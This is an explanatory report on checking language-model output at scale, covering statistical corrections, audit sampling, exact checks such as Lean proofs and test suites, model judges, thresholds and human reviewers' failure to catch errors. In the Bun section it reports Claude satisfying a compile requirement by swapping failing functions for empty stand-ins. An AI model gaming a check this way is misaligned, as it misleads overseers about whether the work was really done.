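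The margin of error depends on how much the differences vary from text to text. The difference is −1 for 7% of texts, +1 for 3% and zero for the other 90%. That gives a variance of 0.10 − 0.04², or 0.0984, and a margin of 1.96 × √(0.0984/500), or about 2.7 points. If the auditors used only their 500 human labels, the variance would be 0.26 × 0.74, or 0.1924, and the margin would be 3.8 points. Without the model, they would have to check nearly 1,000 texts to get the margin down to 2.7 points.

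Trusting the model completely would give a much worse estimate. With 100,000 labels, the usual formula gives a rate of 30% plus or minus 0.3 points, which looks precise but is four points off the corrected figure. Yet the model's labels match people's on 90% of texts, which many organisations would consider good enough.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, gave the method its name. They acknowledge that the simple version for averages is what survey statisticians call the difference estimator. Their paper extended the idea to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities, with a guarantee that needs no assumptions about how good the model is. (Their formula gives 2.8 points in the example, because it treats the 100,000 texts as a sample from some larger population.)

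A bad model can't make the method invalid, but it can make the margin of error wider than it would be with the human labels alone. Suppose the model still marks 30% of items as positive, but 17% of all items are false positives and 13% are false negatives. The corrected rate is again 26%, but the margin grows to 4.8 points, a point wider than if the model were ignored. *PPI++* (2023) deals with this by choosing how much to rely on the model, from not at all to fully. In large samples, the best choice gives a margin of about 3.7 points with the bad model, slightly better than the human labels alone, and about 2.5 points with the good one. Choi and colleagues point out that when there are few human labels, estimating how much to rely on the model adds uncertainty.

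For the method to work, analysts have to draw the sample at random from the same batch. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) adds that the model's predictions must be independent of the human labels used to correct them. If an analyst keeps rewriting the prompt until the model matches those 500 labels, the model will be more accurate on the sample than on the other 99,500 texts, and the correction will be too small. The analyst should tune the prompt on one set of labels and use another for the correction.

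The correction also doesn't improve any single label. An auditor can estimate from the sample that about 7,000 of the 30,000 texts marked positive are really negative, but not which 7,000. The method is therefore suitable for estimating totals, but it does very little for a person whose case is among the mislabeled ones.

### From totals to comparisons

Researchers often care less about a total than about how a label varies with something else, such as whether hate speech is more common among supporters of one party. They usually use a regression, which estimates how an outcome changes with one or more explanatory variables. If the AI model mislabels posts by one party's supporters more often, an uncorrected regression will mix those errors with the real difference.

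Statistical results can be unreliable even when the labels behind them are highly accurate. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, simulated a regression on labels that were 90% accurate. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time.

Design-based supervised learning gives every text a corrected score and then runs an ordinary regression on the scores. The score is the predicted label, *g*, if nobody checked the text, and *g* + (*Y* − *g*)/*π* if somebody did, where *Y* is the human label and *π* is the chance the text had of being checked.

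In the example with 100,000 texts and 500 checks, *π* is 0.5%, so dividing by *π* means multiplying by 200. If the prediction is the model's own label, a checked text that the model wrongly marked positive scores 1 + 200 × (0 − 1), or −199. The score is this extreme because each checked text stands in for 200. The 35 false positives outnumber the 15 false negatives by 20, which lowers the average score by 200 × 20/100,000, or four percentage points. The average is then 26%, the same answer as before.

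With a score for each text, the correction is applied where the errors are. In the earlier example of a company with two offices, the model missed complaints in handwritten letters, so it put office A's complaint rate at 15% instead of 30%, below office B's 20%. Suppose each office has 10,000 letters and people check a random 5% of them. Office A's 500 checked letters will include about 75 complaints that the model missed, and each adds 20 to A's total. This raises A's rate to about 30% and leaves B's at 20%, which puts the offices in the right order even if nobody at the company knows that handwriting was the problem.

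The full method improves on the language model's labels before correcting them. It fits a small statistical model to the checked texts to predict the human label from the language model's label and other facts about the text. It splits the texts into groups and makes the predictions for each group using only human labels from the other groups, so a text's own human label never affects its prediction.

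Egami and colleagues prove that the results are reliable in large samples, no matter how biased the labels are, as long as every text had a known, non-zero chance of being checked. Researchers can usually arrange this when they have the whole collection from the start. It is harder when new documents keep arriving, because documents that arrive in June had no chance of being included in a sample drawn in March.

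Researchers can get more information from the same human labels by asking the model for probabilities. A reply of "70% opinion, 30% fact" contains more information than "opinion". Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, compared probabilities with plain labels on news sentences, online comments and protest reports, using three models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. With a simpler correction like prediction-powered inference, probabilities reduced the error in the regression results by 3% to 21%. With design-based supervised learning, which already makes better use of plain labels, they reduced it by about 1% to 4%. The probabilities don't have to be accurate, because the human labels correct them. On the online comments, however, the simpler correction still did worse with two of the three models than human labels alone.

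### Choosing which outputs to check

If a model is right 95% of the time, about 19 of every 20 checks in a simple random sample will confirm a correct answer. Auditors can try to make better use of their checks by sampling some kinds of output more often than others, provided they allow for this when they calculate the error rate.

Choi and colleagues group outputs by the model's stated confidence, check a random sample within each group, and weight each group's accuracy by its share of the batch. This works even though models tend to be overconfident, because the confidence scores only have to separate outputs that are more often right from those that are less often right.

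In one test, GPT-5.5's answers to a set of multiple-choice questions were grouped by confidence, and 200 were checked to estimate its accuracy, which was actually 80.5%. Sampling each group in proportion to its size gave a typical error of 2.5 points, only slightly better than the roughly 2.8 points that the usual formula gives for a simple random sample of 200. Taking the same number from every group was considerably worse, with a typical error of 4.6 points, because it used up checks on groups that contained very few answers.

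*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that sets each output's chance of an audit as the output arrives, using the results of earlier audits to judge which outputs are hardest to predict. A random draw then decides whether a person checks the output. The chance never falls below a fixed minimum, so even outputs that look easy sometimes get checked.

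Because people check difficult outputs more often under this method, a plain average of the checked outputs would give a misleading error rate. Suppose 200 outputs out of 1,000 are difficult and 30% of those are wrong, while only 2.5% of the other 800 are wrong. The batch contains 80 errors, a rate of 8%. If people check half of the difficult outputs and a tenth of the easy ones, they will find about 30 errors among the difficult outputs and two among the easy ones. That is 32 errors in 180 checks, or about 18%. Inverse weighting fixes this by dividing each result by its chance of being checked. The 30 difficult errors count twice each and the two easy ones count ten times each, which gives 60 + 20 = 80, the number of errors in the batch.

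Gao and colleagues also address when to stop sampling. An ordinary 95% interval is valid for a sample size chosen in advance. If auditors check results as they come in and stop when they like them, the interval will miss the true value more than 5% of the time. The new method produces an interval that stays valid however often auditors look and whenever they stop.

It does this with an imaginary gambler for each possible value of the true rate. Each gambler starts with $1 and uses it to bet against that value as the audit results come in. If the value is right, the bets are fair, and a gambler making fair bets has at most a 5% chance of ever turning $1 into $20. So when a gambler reaches $20, the method rules out that gambler's value. The remaining values form the 95% range.

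Gao and colleagues tested this on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two chatbots' answers and choose the better one. They estimated how often DeepSeek-V4-Pro would choose the same answer as a person, which was about 62% of the time. Their method needed about 870 human labels to narrow the estimate to a range ten percentage points wide, while the best competing method that also allows stopping at any time needed about 1,100. On two sets of news items, their method needed 15% and 17% fewer labels to reach the same width.

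That flexibility requires more labels, however. An auditor who fixed the sample size in advance, drew a simple random sample and ignored the models would need only about 360 labels for a range ten points wide. Adaptive auditing makes most sense for a continuous stream of outputs, which somebody has to keep monitoring and may need to act on at any moment. For a single finished batch, a fixed sample size is simpler and probably requires fewer labels.

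Simulations in the same paper also cast some doubt on the intuitive approach of concentrating audits on outputs where the models disagree. This did markedly worse than auditing all outputs at the same rate. The unpredictability of the human label was a better guide, and the method had to learn how unpredictable labels were from earlier audits.

Gao and colleagues assume that the human labels contain no errors and that the kind of output doesn't change over time. An organisation with a changing workload can't rely indefinitely on what it learned from old audits, because drift makes the second assumption false.

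### Testing whether a model can replace an annotator

Before starting a large run, researchers may want to know whether the model could replace one of the human labellers. An accuracy figure doesn't settle this, because people also disagree with one another. A model that matches the majority view 78% of the time might be better or worse than a typical labeller.

The alternative annotator test, or alt-test, compares the model with each person directly. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) recommends having at least three people label the same 50 to 100 items. The test sets one of them aside, say Ana, and compares how well she and the model agree with the others. On each item, whichever of the two agrees better gets a point, and a tie gives both a point. The test repeats this for every annotator. The model passes if it beats at least half of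 them, after a statistical allowance for chance.

"Beats" is generous, because the test gives the model a head start. Calderon and colleagues suggest 10 percentage points against casual online workers, 15 against trained annotators and 20 against experts, on the grounds that experts cost more to employ. A model can therefore pass the test while doing noticeably worse than the expert it would replace. The size of the head start often decides the result: nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset when it was above 30 points, and nearly all failed when it was below 5. The models were from 2024, so newer ones would probably do better, but anyone using the test still has to justify the head start they choose.

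A model can also pass for poor reasons. In a set of ratings of machine-written summaries, a small model called Mistral passed on factual consistency, where human raters had given the top score 89% of the time. Mistral gave the top score much more often than the other models did. When faults are rare, a model that approves nearly every summary will agree with people most of the time, even if it misses the faults it is being used to find. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving rare labels more weight.

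The alt-test needs the same people to label all the items, which is often impractical. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. It repeatedly draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's label and measures how much the agreement among the three changes. The model passes if the test can rule out, at the 5% significance level, that disagreement grows by more than a tenth. About 100 items are often enough.

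Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets, though not in every combination. With a standard step-by-step reasoning prompt, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations, and with the best prompt for each model they passed in 95. Every model passed at judging the sentiment of restaurant reviews, but none passed at judging persuasiveness. Passing on one task is therefore weak evidence that a model will pass on another.

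One of the datasets, a collection of small images, had known correct answers, so it could be used to check the test itself. In nine combinations of model and prompt, the model was at least as accurate as the human annotators, and it passed in eight of them. It was less accurate in the other 36 and passed in none. That is encouraging, but a model that passes against the whole group of annotators can still fail against part of it. On a set of chatbot conversations that people had rated for safety, four models passed overall, but three of them failed when the test used only the ratings from Latinx annotators.

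Neither test can detect a mistake that the model shares with the human annotators. If they all read sarcastic compliments as praise, and the model does too, agreement will be high and the model will pass. A model that spotted the sarcasm would score lower. Omar and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Random audits, elusion tests and prediction-powered inference share it, because they all treat the human label as the truth. A bigger sample would only measure agreement with the same mistaken annotators more precisely. Where possible, auditors should check some of their sample against firmer evidence than opinion, such as a payslip or a court record.

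## The case for automated checks with escalation to people

The department in the last section could have software check all one million outputs and pick out 300 doubtful ones for people to review. If a third of those were wrong, reviewers would correct 100 mistakes in the same 150 hours it takes them to check 300 random outputs and correct about six. This is why engineers tend to prefer automated checks.

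People couldn't tell from those 300 outputs how many mistakes are left, though, because the software picked them for looking bad. The arrangement therefore works only as well as the check, which could be anything from software that verifies a mathematical proof to a second model's assessment of the first one's work.

### Exact checks

An exact check applies a fixed rule, so it gives the same verdict every time and costs almost nothing to run on a million outputs. The simplest rules check format, such as whether a date exists or a label is on the permitted list. Others compare numbers, such as whether an invoice's lines add up to its total. For the VA contracts, comparing the tool's figures with payment records would have exposed many of those it wrongly valued at $34 million. A rule that sent any contract with "not found" in every field to a person would have caught the ceiling-lift contract.

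Software can also check quotations. A prompt can require the model to follow each statement in a summary with a word-for-word quotation from the source. A script then searches the source for each quotation and rejects the summary if any is missing. This catches invented quotations, but it doesn't check whether a real quotation supports the statement beside it or whether the summary left out a fact.

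*Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (Tichý, Marklová and colleagues, 2026) tested 48 models on nine language tasks, though not every model on every task. One task was to modernise the spelling of English texts written between 1500 and 1650. Most models got more than 97% of the words right, but one got only 32%, because it often returned a label such as "no_change" instead of the modern spelling. A rule comparing each reply with the original word would have caught this.

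Another task was to give the dictionary form of Old English words, for example *cuman* ("to come") for *com*. The researchers used a validator, a program that looks up each answer in an Old English dictionary and accepts it if it is listed as the right part of speech. Otherwise, the program finds up to 30 similar dictionary words and sends them to the model, which tries again. The program corrects some small spelling differences itself.

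Accuracy rose in all 13 runs, by a median of 6.5 percentage points. The validator intervened on 3,418 of 36,998 answers (about 9%), correcting 2,715 wrong answers and spoiling 220 right ones. When it used only its own spelling corrections, it fixed 560 of 563 answers and spoiled one. The other 219 spoiled answers came from sending the word back to the model.

In the best run, 98.7% of the final answers were right, leaving about 36 mistakes in 2,846 words. Most of those were presumably real dictionary words that were wrong in context. The benchmark's Middle English task has a similar problem, where *loues* can spell either "loaves" or "loves". Both are nouns in the dictionary, so a dictionary check would accept either.

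### Proofs that nobody has to read

Mathematics has the strictest exact check. Lean is a programming language in which people or models can write a theorem and its proof as code. A small core program, the kernel, then tests whether each step follows from the rules of logic and rejects the proof if any step doesn't. The test is the same whether a professor or a language model wrote the proof, and however long it took to write.

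Language models now produce proofs in bulk. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes a 6 October release covering 372 mathematical problems. The three withdrawn manuscripts contained errors. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, and many but not all of the proofs came with Lean versions. Reading 722 research papers closely would take specialists years of combined work. Where a Lean version exists, a computer can check the proof, so nobody has to read it to know that the theorem is true.

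Somebody has to read the theorem, because Lean only confirms the statement written in Lean, which may differ from the one in the paper. On 26 October, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that their models had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 27-year-old conjecture that the number of steps needed to solve a certain kind of logic puzzle grows exponentially with the puzzle's size. Both refutations have Lean proofs. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, compared OpenAI's Lean statement with the announced result. He found that it states the intended result correctly but with a weaker limit on the number of steps. That limit is still below exponential, so the hypothesis is false either way.

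Anthropic used AI models to compare its Lean proof with the printed one, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026). The headline's objection is reasonable for that comparison, since a model could overlook a mismatch between the two versions, but it doesn't apply to the Lean proof itself, which Lean's kernel checked.

A correct theorem may also have no practical use. Szeider calculated that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possible solution on any puzzle small enough to fit in a computer's memory. A proof checker would not have detected this problem. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the manuscripts released that day as "raw research data", and the company asked outside experts to organise groups to make sense of them.

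The kernel is software, so it can have bugs. Release notes from Lean (2026) describe one, fixed in July, that allowed a maliciously written program to get a false theorem accepted as proved.

### A million lines of code

Software tests are also exact, but they cover only the situations somebody thought to test. Bun is a program for running JavaScript, the main programming language of the web, and developers download it more than 22 million times a month. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Anthropic's Claude to translate it from the programming language Zig to Rust. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that the job took 11 days and added about a million lines of code, with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once.

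Bun already had a large set of tests, each of which runs part of the program and compares the result with the correct one. On Linux, about 60,000 tests made nearly 1.4 million comparisons. They were written in a third language, TypeScript, so the same tests worked on the old version and the new one. The first full runs on the new version failed in 972 test files, and two days later only 23 were still failing. Nobody deleted or skipped any tests, and Sumner adopted the new code after confirming that the tests were really running and that every one passed on every type of computer.

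Models sometimes satisfy a check without doing the work. The code had to compile, or be turned into a working program, before the tests could run. When Claude was told to make the code compile, it replaced some of the functions causing errors with empty stand-ins. Sumner noticed and added a rule for the copies of Claude reviewing the code, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

By July the team knew of 19 things that the translation had broken, all since fixed. In one case, a single line of code both carried out a step and checked the result. Rust leaves that kind of line out of the version that goes to users, so the step ran only in the developers' version. In another, Claude had left a temporary value in place, which cut the number of long file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, a limit that some real projects exceeded. One command printed the package name oxfmt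 as "oxfmtr".

Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, objects in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) that the old code had passed the same tests and was still full of bugs. He asks why those tests should be good enough for a million lines of unreviewed code. He is right that code can pass the tests and still have bugs. But Sumner was translating a program, so the new version mainly had to behave like the old one, and the tests are better evidence of that than of bug-free code. The new version also fixes 128 bugs that were still in the last Zig release. The count of 19 includes only faults found in the first two months, but the code was heavily used in that time. Willison (2026) found the Rust version inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which runs on millions of devices.

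Calling the code "unreviewed" is also too strong. Two copies of Claude reviewed each change, and Sumner read much, but not all, of the new code side by side with the old. He estimates that translating it by hand would have taken three engineers a year.

A company that asks a model to write a new program would have less to check the result against. It has no old version to compare the program with, and if the model also writes the tests, the program and the tests can contain the same misunderstanding.

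### Looking for signs of doubt

Most bulk work has no exact check. Nobody can write a simple rule that decides whether a letter is a complaint or a summary is fair, which is why organisations use language models for these jobs. Checks on this work instead look for signs that an answer may be wrong.

One method is for software to run the same prompt several times and keep the most common answer, a technique researchers call self-consistency. Models generate text partly at random, so the answer can change from one run to the next. If each of five runs were right 80% of the time and the runs were independent, the majority would be right 94% of the time.

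The runs aren't independent, because they use the same model and the same prompt. Suppose 1,000 letters each need a yes or no, and the model is right 95% of the time on 900 of them. The prompt is misleading for the other 100, and the model is right only 10% of the time on those. A single run gets about 865 letters right, and a majority vote of five runs gets about 900. The vote removes nearly all the random errors, so almost all the remaining errors are systematic ones caused by the misleading prompt.

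If the software accepted only unanimous votes and sent the rest to people, it would accept 755 letters in this example, 59 of them with wrong answers, and reviewers would get the other 245. The error rate among accepted letters would be about 8%, compared with 13.5% for a single run over the whole batch. However, more than half of the misleading letters would be accepted because all five votes gave the same wrong answer. Most of the letters sent to reviewers would already have a correct majority answer.

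Tichý and colleagues found that repeatable labels are not always accurate. When they lowered the temperature, which controls randomness, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave identical labels every time it repeated one task, but the quality of those labels was relatively low.

Voting also requires answers that software can match. "She left in March 2019" and "The claimant moved out in March 2019" may mean the same thing but have few words in common. Semantic entropy, a measure that researchers at the University of Oxford developed, deals with this by grouping answers by meaning. A model compares the answers in pairs and puts two in the same group if each implies the other. If *p*ᵢ is the share of answers in group *i*, then:

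semantic entropy = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ

Ten answers that all mean the same thing score 0, and ten that all mean different things score about 2.3. If seven give one date, two give another and one gives a third, the score is 0.8. A high score suggests that the model is guessing, so the software sends the item to a person. Ten answers that all make the same mistake still score 0. The method also costs more than ten times as much as a single run, because the model has to compare the answers as well as write them.

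Stated confidence is much cheaper, since the prompt only has to ask for a number along with the answer. Some suppliers also let software read the probability the model gave each word it chose. Confidence is well calibrated if, for example, answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. Tichý and colleagues show one run where researchers could use confidence to find the likely mistakes, and another where the model was too overconfident for them to do so. A team therefore has to check calibration on its own task before relying on confidence.

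Another option is to run two different models and send people the items on which the models disagree. This misses any mistake that both models make. Tichý and colleagues compared models on whether Old English nouns were singular or plural, and models from the same family mostly gave similar answers. Two versions of one company's model are therefore probably a poor pair.

### Model judges

A model judge is a language model that grades another model's output. It receives the output, a list of criteria, and usually the source document, and it returns either a score or a pass/fail grade. Judging can be easier than writing, especially if the question is narrow, such as whether a transcript supports the third sentence of its summary.

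A judge doesn't have to be very accurate to be useful. If 500 of 10,000 summaries contain a serious mistake, and a judge flags 80% of those and 10% of the sound ones, people will have 1,350 summaries to review. The other 8,650 will include 100 bad ones, an error rate of about 1.2% instead of 5%. But someone has to measure the judge's 80% and 10% rates against human labels, and a judge prone to the same mistakes as the first model will catch far fewer of them.

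In the Bun project, the reviewing copies of Claude saw only the changed code, not the author's reasoning, and had instructions to assume the code was wrong. They caught some serious faults in code that looked plausible and compiled without errors. In one case, the code released memory that another part of the program was still using, which can crash the program.

A model may also apply one standard when it writes and another when it judges. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) tested ten models on 491 concepts, such as heart attack or Bayes' rule. When the models gave an example of a concept and then judged whether it was valid, they averaged 0.89 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The average was 0.60 when they produced and then judged a list of examples. Some of a judge's objections may therefore reflect a change of standard instead of a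 real fault.

Choosing the most consistent model doesn't solve the problem. Mancoridis and Hitzig also used a set of clinical mistakes that physicians had confirmed, and the most self-consistent models tended to repeat more of them. This correlation covers only ten models, but it has a plausible explanation. A model that consistently misinterprets a symptom will write the wrong advice and then approve it.

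### Setting the threshold

All these methods can produce a score for each output. Somebody then has to choose a threshold, and the software accepts outputs that score at or above it and sends the rest to a person. Researchers call this selective prediction. A higher threshold means fewer mistakes among the accepted outputs and more work for reviewers.

Suppose an organisation has 100,000 letters to sort and wants an error rate below 2% among those no person reads. People label 1,000 letters chosen at random, and the model is wrong on 70 of them. The organisation then works out what would have happened at three thresholds it chose beforehand. The last two columns show the highest error rate consistent with the labels, at 95% confidence. The final column assumes people label 4,000 letters and find the same proportions.

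| Lowest confidence accepted | Share sent to people | Error among accepted letters | Upper limit with 1,000 labels | Upper limit with 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 50% | 0.8% | 1.8% | 1.2% |
| 90 | 30% | 1.4% | 2.4% | 1.9% |
| 80 | 15% | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.5% |

At a threshold of 90, 10 of the 700 accepted letters in the sample were wrong. That is 1.4%, which is below the 2% target but could be luck, because a true error rate of 2.4% would produce 10 or fewer mistakes about one time in twenty. To be 95% confident of staying below 2%, an organisation with 1,000 labels has to use a threshold of 95 and send half the letters to people.

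Trying many thresholds and keeping whichever passes would weaken this guarantee. The organisation can avoid this by testing the strictest threshold first, moving to looser ones in order, and stopping at the first failure. The chance of choosing a threshold with a true error rate above 2% is then at most 5%.

Labelling another 3,000 letters would bring the total to 4,000, enough for a threshold of 90 to pass. People would then review 30,000 letters instead of 50,000. At five minutes a letter, the extra labelling would take 250 hours and save about 1,670 hours of review.

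Conformal risk control is a related method that gives a slightly different guarantee. Anastasios Angelopoulos and Stephen Bates, two of the researchers behind prediction-powered inference, helped develop it. Here, the method limits the share of *all* letters that are both accepted and wrong. Raising the threshold can only lower that share, and the method depends on this property. With *n* labelled letters, of which *k* would be both accepted and wrong, it picks the lowest threshold for which:

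(*k* + 1)/(*n* + 1) ≤ the target

Adding 1 to the numerator counts the next letter as a mistake. At a threshold of 90, *k* is 10 and the left side is 11/1,001, or 1.1%. At 80, *k* is 25 and the left side is 26/1,001, or 2.6%. For a 2% target, the method therefore gives a threshold of 90, even with only 1,000 labels.

It can accept more letters because its guarantee is weaker. The 2% is a share of the whole batch, so if the software accepted only half the letters, up to 4% of those could be wrong. The guarantee also holds only on average over many samples of labelled letters, so an organisation with an unlucky sample can have a higher error rate. If people will rely on each accepted output, the error rate among accepted outputs is usually the more relevant figure.

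Few public results from real deployments give both the share of answers escalated and the error rate among the rest. The Old English runs come close, with 9% of answers flagged overall and 1.3% wrong at the end of the best run, but the flagged answers went back to a model rather than to a person. Anyone buying such a system should ask for both figures, since it is easy to lower either one by letting the other rise.

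### When new items differ

Both guarantees assume that new items are exchangeable with the ones people labelled, which means that shuffling them together would make no statistical difference. A random sample from a finished batch meets this condition, but letters labelled last spring may not be exchangeable with letters that arrive this autumn.

Suppose the organisation uses the threshold of 90, with 1.4% errors among accepted letters. It then introduces a new claim form, which soon makes up a tenth of the letters. The model misreads one box, so it gets 30% of the new forms wrong, with the same high confidence. The error rate among accepted letters rises to about 4.3%, but the share sent to people stays at 30%, so reviewers wouldn't notice the problem from their workload. Random audits of accepted letters would reveal it.

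The guarantees can also hide a high error rate that one group of letters had from the start. The overall error rate can be 1.4% while the rate for letters in Welsh is 10%, if those are only a small part of the batch. The organisation can set a separate threshold for Welsh letters, but only if it suspects a difference and has enough labelled examples.

Even if everything works as planned, the result depends on how well people review the doubtful items. At a threshold of 90, they get 30,000 letters, of which about 6,000 are wrong. If they miss a fifth of those, about 1,200 mistakes will get through, more than the roughly 1,000 in the 70,000 letters that nobody read.

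## Do human reviewers catch errors at high volume?

The last calculation assumed that reviewers miss a fifth of the wrong letters. In most experiments with language-model output, people miss more than that. This matters most for the first view, because the reviewer may be the only safeguard under per-item review.

Reviewers miss mistakes mainly because they have too little time, stop looking hard when mistakes are rare, or believe the model over the evidence in front of them. Hiring more reviewers helps with the lack of time but may do nothing about the other two problems.

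### What review leaves behind

Suppose a model writes 10,000 case summaries and 500 of them (5%) contain a serious mistake. If reviewers catch and correct 60% of those, 200 remain, so the error rate after review is 2%. In general, if the initial error rate is *e* and reviewers correct a fraction *c* of the errors, the remaining error rate is *e*(1 − *c*). In this example, it would be 3.5% if reviewers caught 30% of the errors and 4.5% if they caught 10%.

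The catch rate depends partly on how long people look. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models checking with a formula from search theory, the mathematics of looking for hidden objects:

catch rate = 1 − exp(−*t*/*k*)

Here *t* is the number of minutes spent checking and *k* is the average time it takes to find a mistake that is there. If five minutes of checking catches 60% of mistakes, *k* is about five and a half minutes, and the formula gives these results for the 10,000 summaries:

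| Time per summary | Total review time | Mistakes caught | Mistakes left | Error rate after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 1,667 hours | 84% | 80 | 0.8% |
| 5 minutes | 833 hours | 60% | 200 | 2.0% |
| 2 minutes | 333 hours | 31% | 347 | 3.5% |
| 1 minute | 167 hours | 17% | 416 | 4.2% |
| 10 seconds | 28 hours | 3% | 485 | 4.8% |

Cutting the check from five minutes to one saves about 670 hours and lets through about 220 more mistakes, or one more mistake for every three hours saved. The shorter check is worthwhile if a mistake takes ten minutes to fix later, but not if it leads to an appeal.

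Reviewers can also spoil correct outputs. If they wrongly change 1% of the 9,500 good summaries, they add 95 mistakes. They would then have to fix 19% of the 500 bad summaries to offset those mistakes.

### Too little time

One of the best-documented cases of nominal review involves Cigna, a large American health insurer. In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a Cigna system called PxDx, which compared each claim's diagnosis with a list of tests and procedures the company would pay for. If they didn't match, the system passed the claim to a company doctor to sign the denial. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours altogether. One doctor denied about 60,000 claims in a single month.

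Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said the system sped up payment for routine, fairly cheap procedures, and nobody went without care because the check took place after treatment. But patients could still be left with the bill. A congressional committee asked the company for documents, and patients sued in California in July 2023. In 2025 a judge allowed part of that case to proceed.

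PxDx was a simple matching rule, and nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so the case is weak evidence of how well doctors catch errors when they try. It does show that doctors can sign every decision with almost no review.

Language models add to the time pressure because they produce text much faster than people can check it. Tate and Yang, in *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*, describe a model producing a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, which an expert then needs hours to check and correct. They estimate that the reviewer's share of the work has risen from about 20% to over 80%. These are rough figures from a discussion with people in industry, who also said reviewers sometimes "let it go" because they can't keep up.

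Australian government agencies made a similar assumption about reviewers' time when they trialled Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant built into office software. They relied largely on users to check its output. *Risk Regulation of Generative AI* (Lamchek and Trieu, 2026), which draws on interviews with people involved in the trial, reports that those users lacked time, knowledge and experience.

### When mistakes are rare

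People get worse at spotting something the longer they watch for it and the less often it appears, a finding that *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) describes as well documented. The psychologist Norman Mackworth ran the classic experiment in the 1940s to find out why British radar operators missed submarines late in a watch. He had people watch a pointer move round a dial in small steps and press a key whenever it made a double step. They missed about 15% of the double steps in the first half-hour and more than 25% in each half-hour after that.

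People also miss more of the things they are looking for when those things are rare. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

Experts also miss more at work when what they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a clinic's ordinary screening work, where well under 1% of images show cancer. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When radiologists read the same set in a test where half the images showed cancer, 12% of the cancers were missed.

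Checking a summary differs from searching an image, so the effect may differ in size. The closest evidence with language models comes from programming. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers six short tasks each, to complete with a coding agent (an AI tool that edits code directly). In two tasks, the agent's code passed the automatic checks but contained a hidden fault. The programmers knew that the checks covered only basic functions, and they could keep working until they were satisfied. They fixed 28 of 71 hidden faults, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five.

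Two other tasks had faults that made the checks fail visibly. Programmers fixed a hidden fault in 12 of 24 cases when it came in the next task, but in only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The samples are small and some faults were harder than others, although the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty. A visible failure may make people more careful, but apparently not for long. Four of the six tasks in this experiment contained a fault, so somebody reviewing a model that is wrong 1% of the time would be reminded to be careful far less often.

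Reviewers may also check less because checking can take more time than it saves. Lijo calculates the error rate below which this happens. If it takes five minutes on average to find a mistake, ten minutes to fix it immediately and ten hours to deal with it later, that rate is 5/(600 − 10), or about 0.85%. Under these assumptions, a sensible reviewer checks less as the AI improves, so the work gets faster but about 0.85% of outputs remain wrong until the AI's own error rate falls below that.

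A better model can therefore make review less worthwhile even as the results improve. If the share of bad summaries falls from 5% to 0.5% and the catch rate falls from 60% to 20%, the error rate after review still drops from 2% to 0.4%. But reviewers who spend five minutes on each of the 10,000 summaries now find 10 bad ones instead of 300, so the review time for each one found rises from just under three hours to 83. Even if the catch rate stayed at 60%, it would rise to 28 hours.

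### Accepting the model's mistake

Automation bias can affect even attentive reviewers with plenty of time. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 in which 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. All of them had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations, but for half of the doctors the researchers had deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

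Those doctors scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for doctors whose recommendations had no planted errors. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. Only half of the cases contained errors, so the effect on those cases was presumably about twice as large. The doctors had 75 minutes, more than 12 minutes a case, so lack of time probably doesn't explain the gap. Not everyone looked at the recommendations. About 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

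*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about food stamps, either alone or with a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers decided in advance which suggestions would be wrong. On the questions with wrong suggestions, caseworkers working alone had an accuracy of 38%, and those who saw the suggestions scored 18 percentage points lower. On easy questions, wrong suggestions reduced accuracy by about two-thirds.

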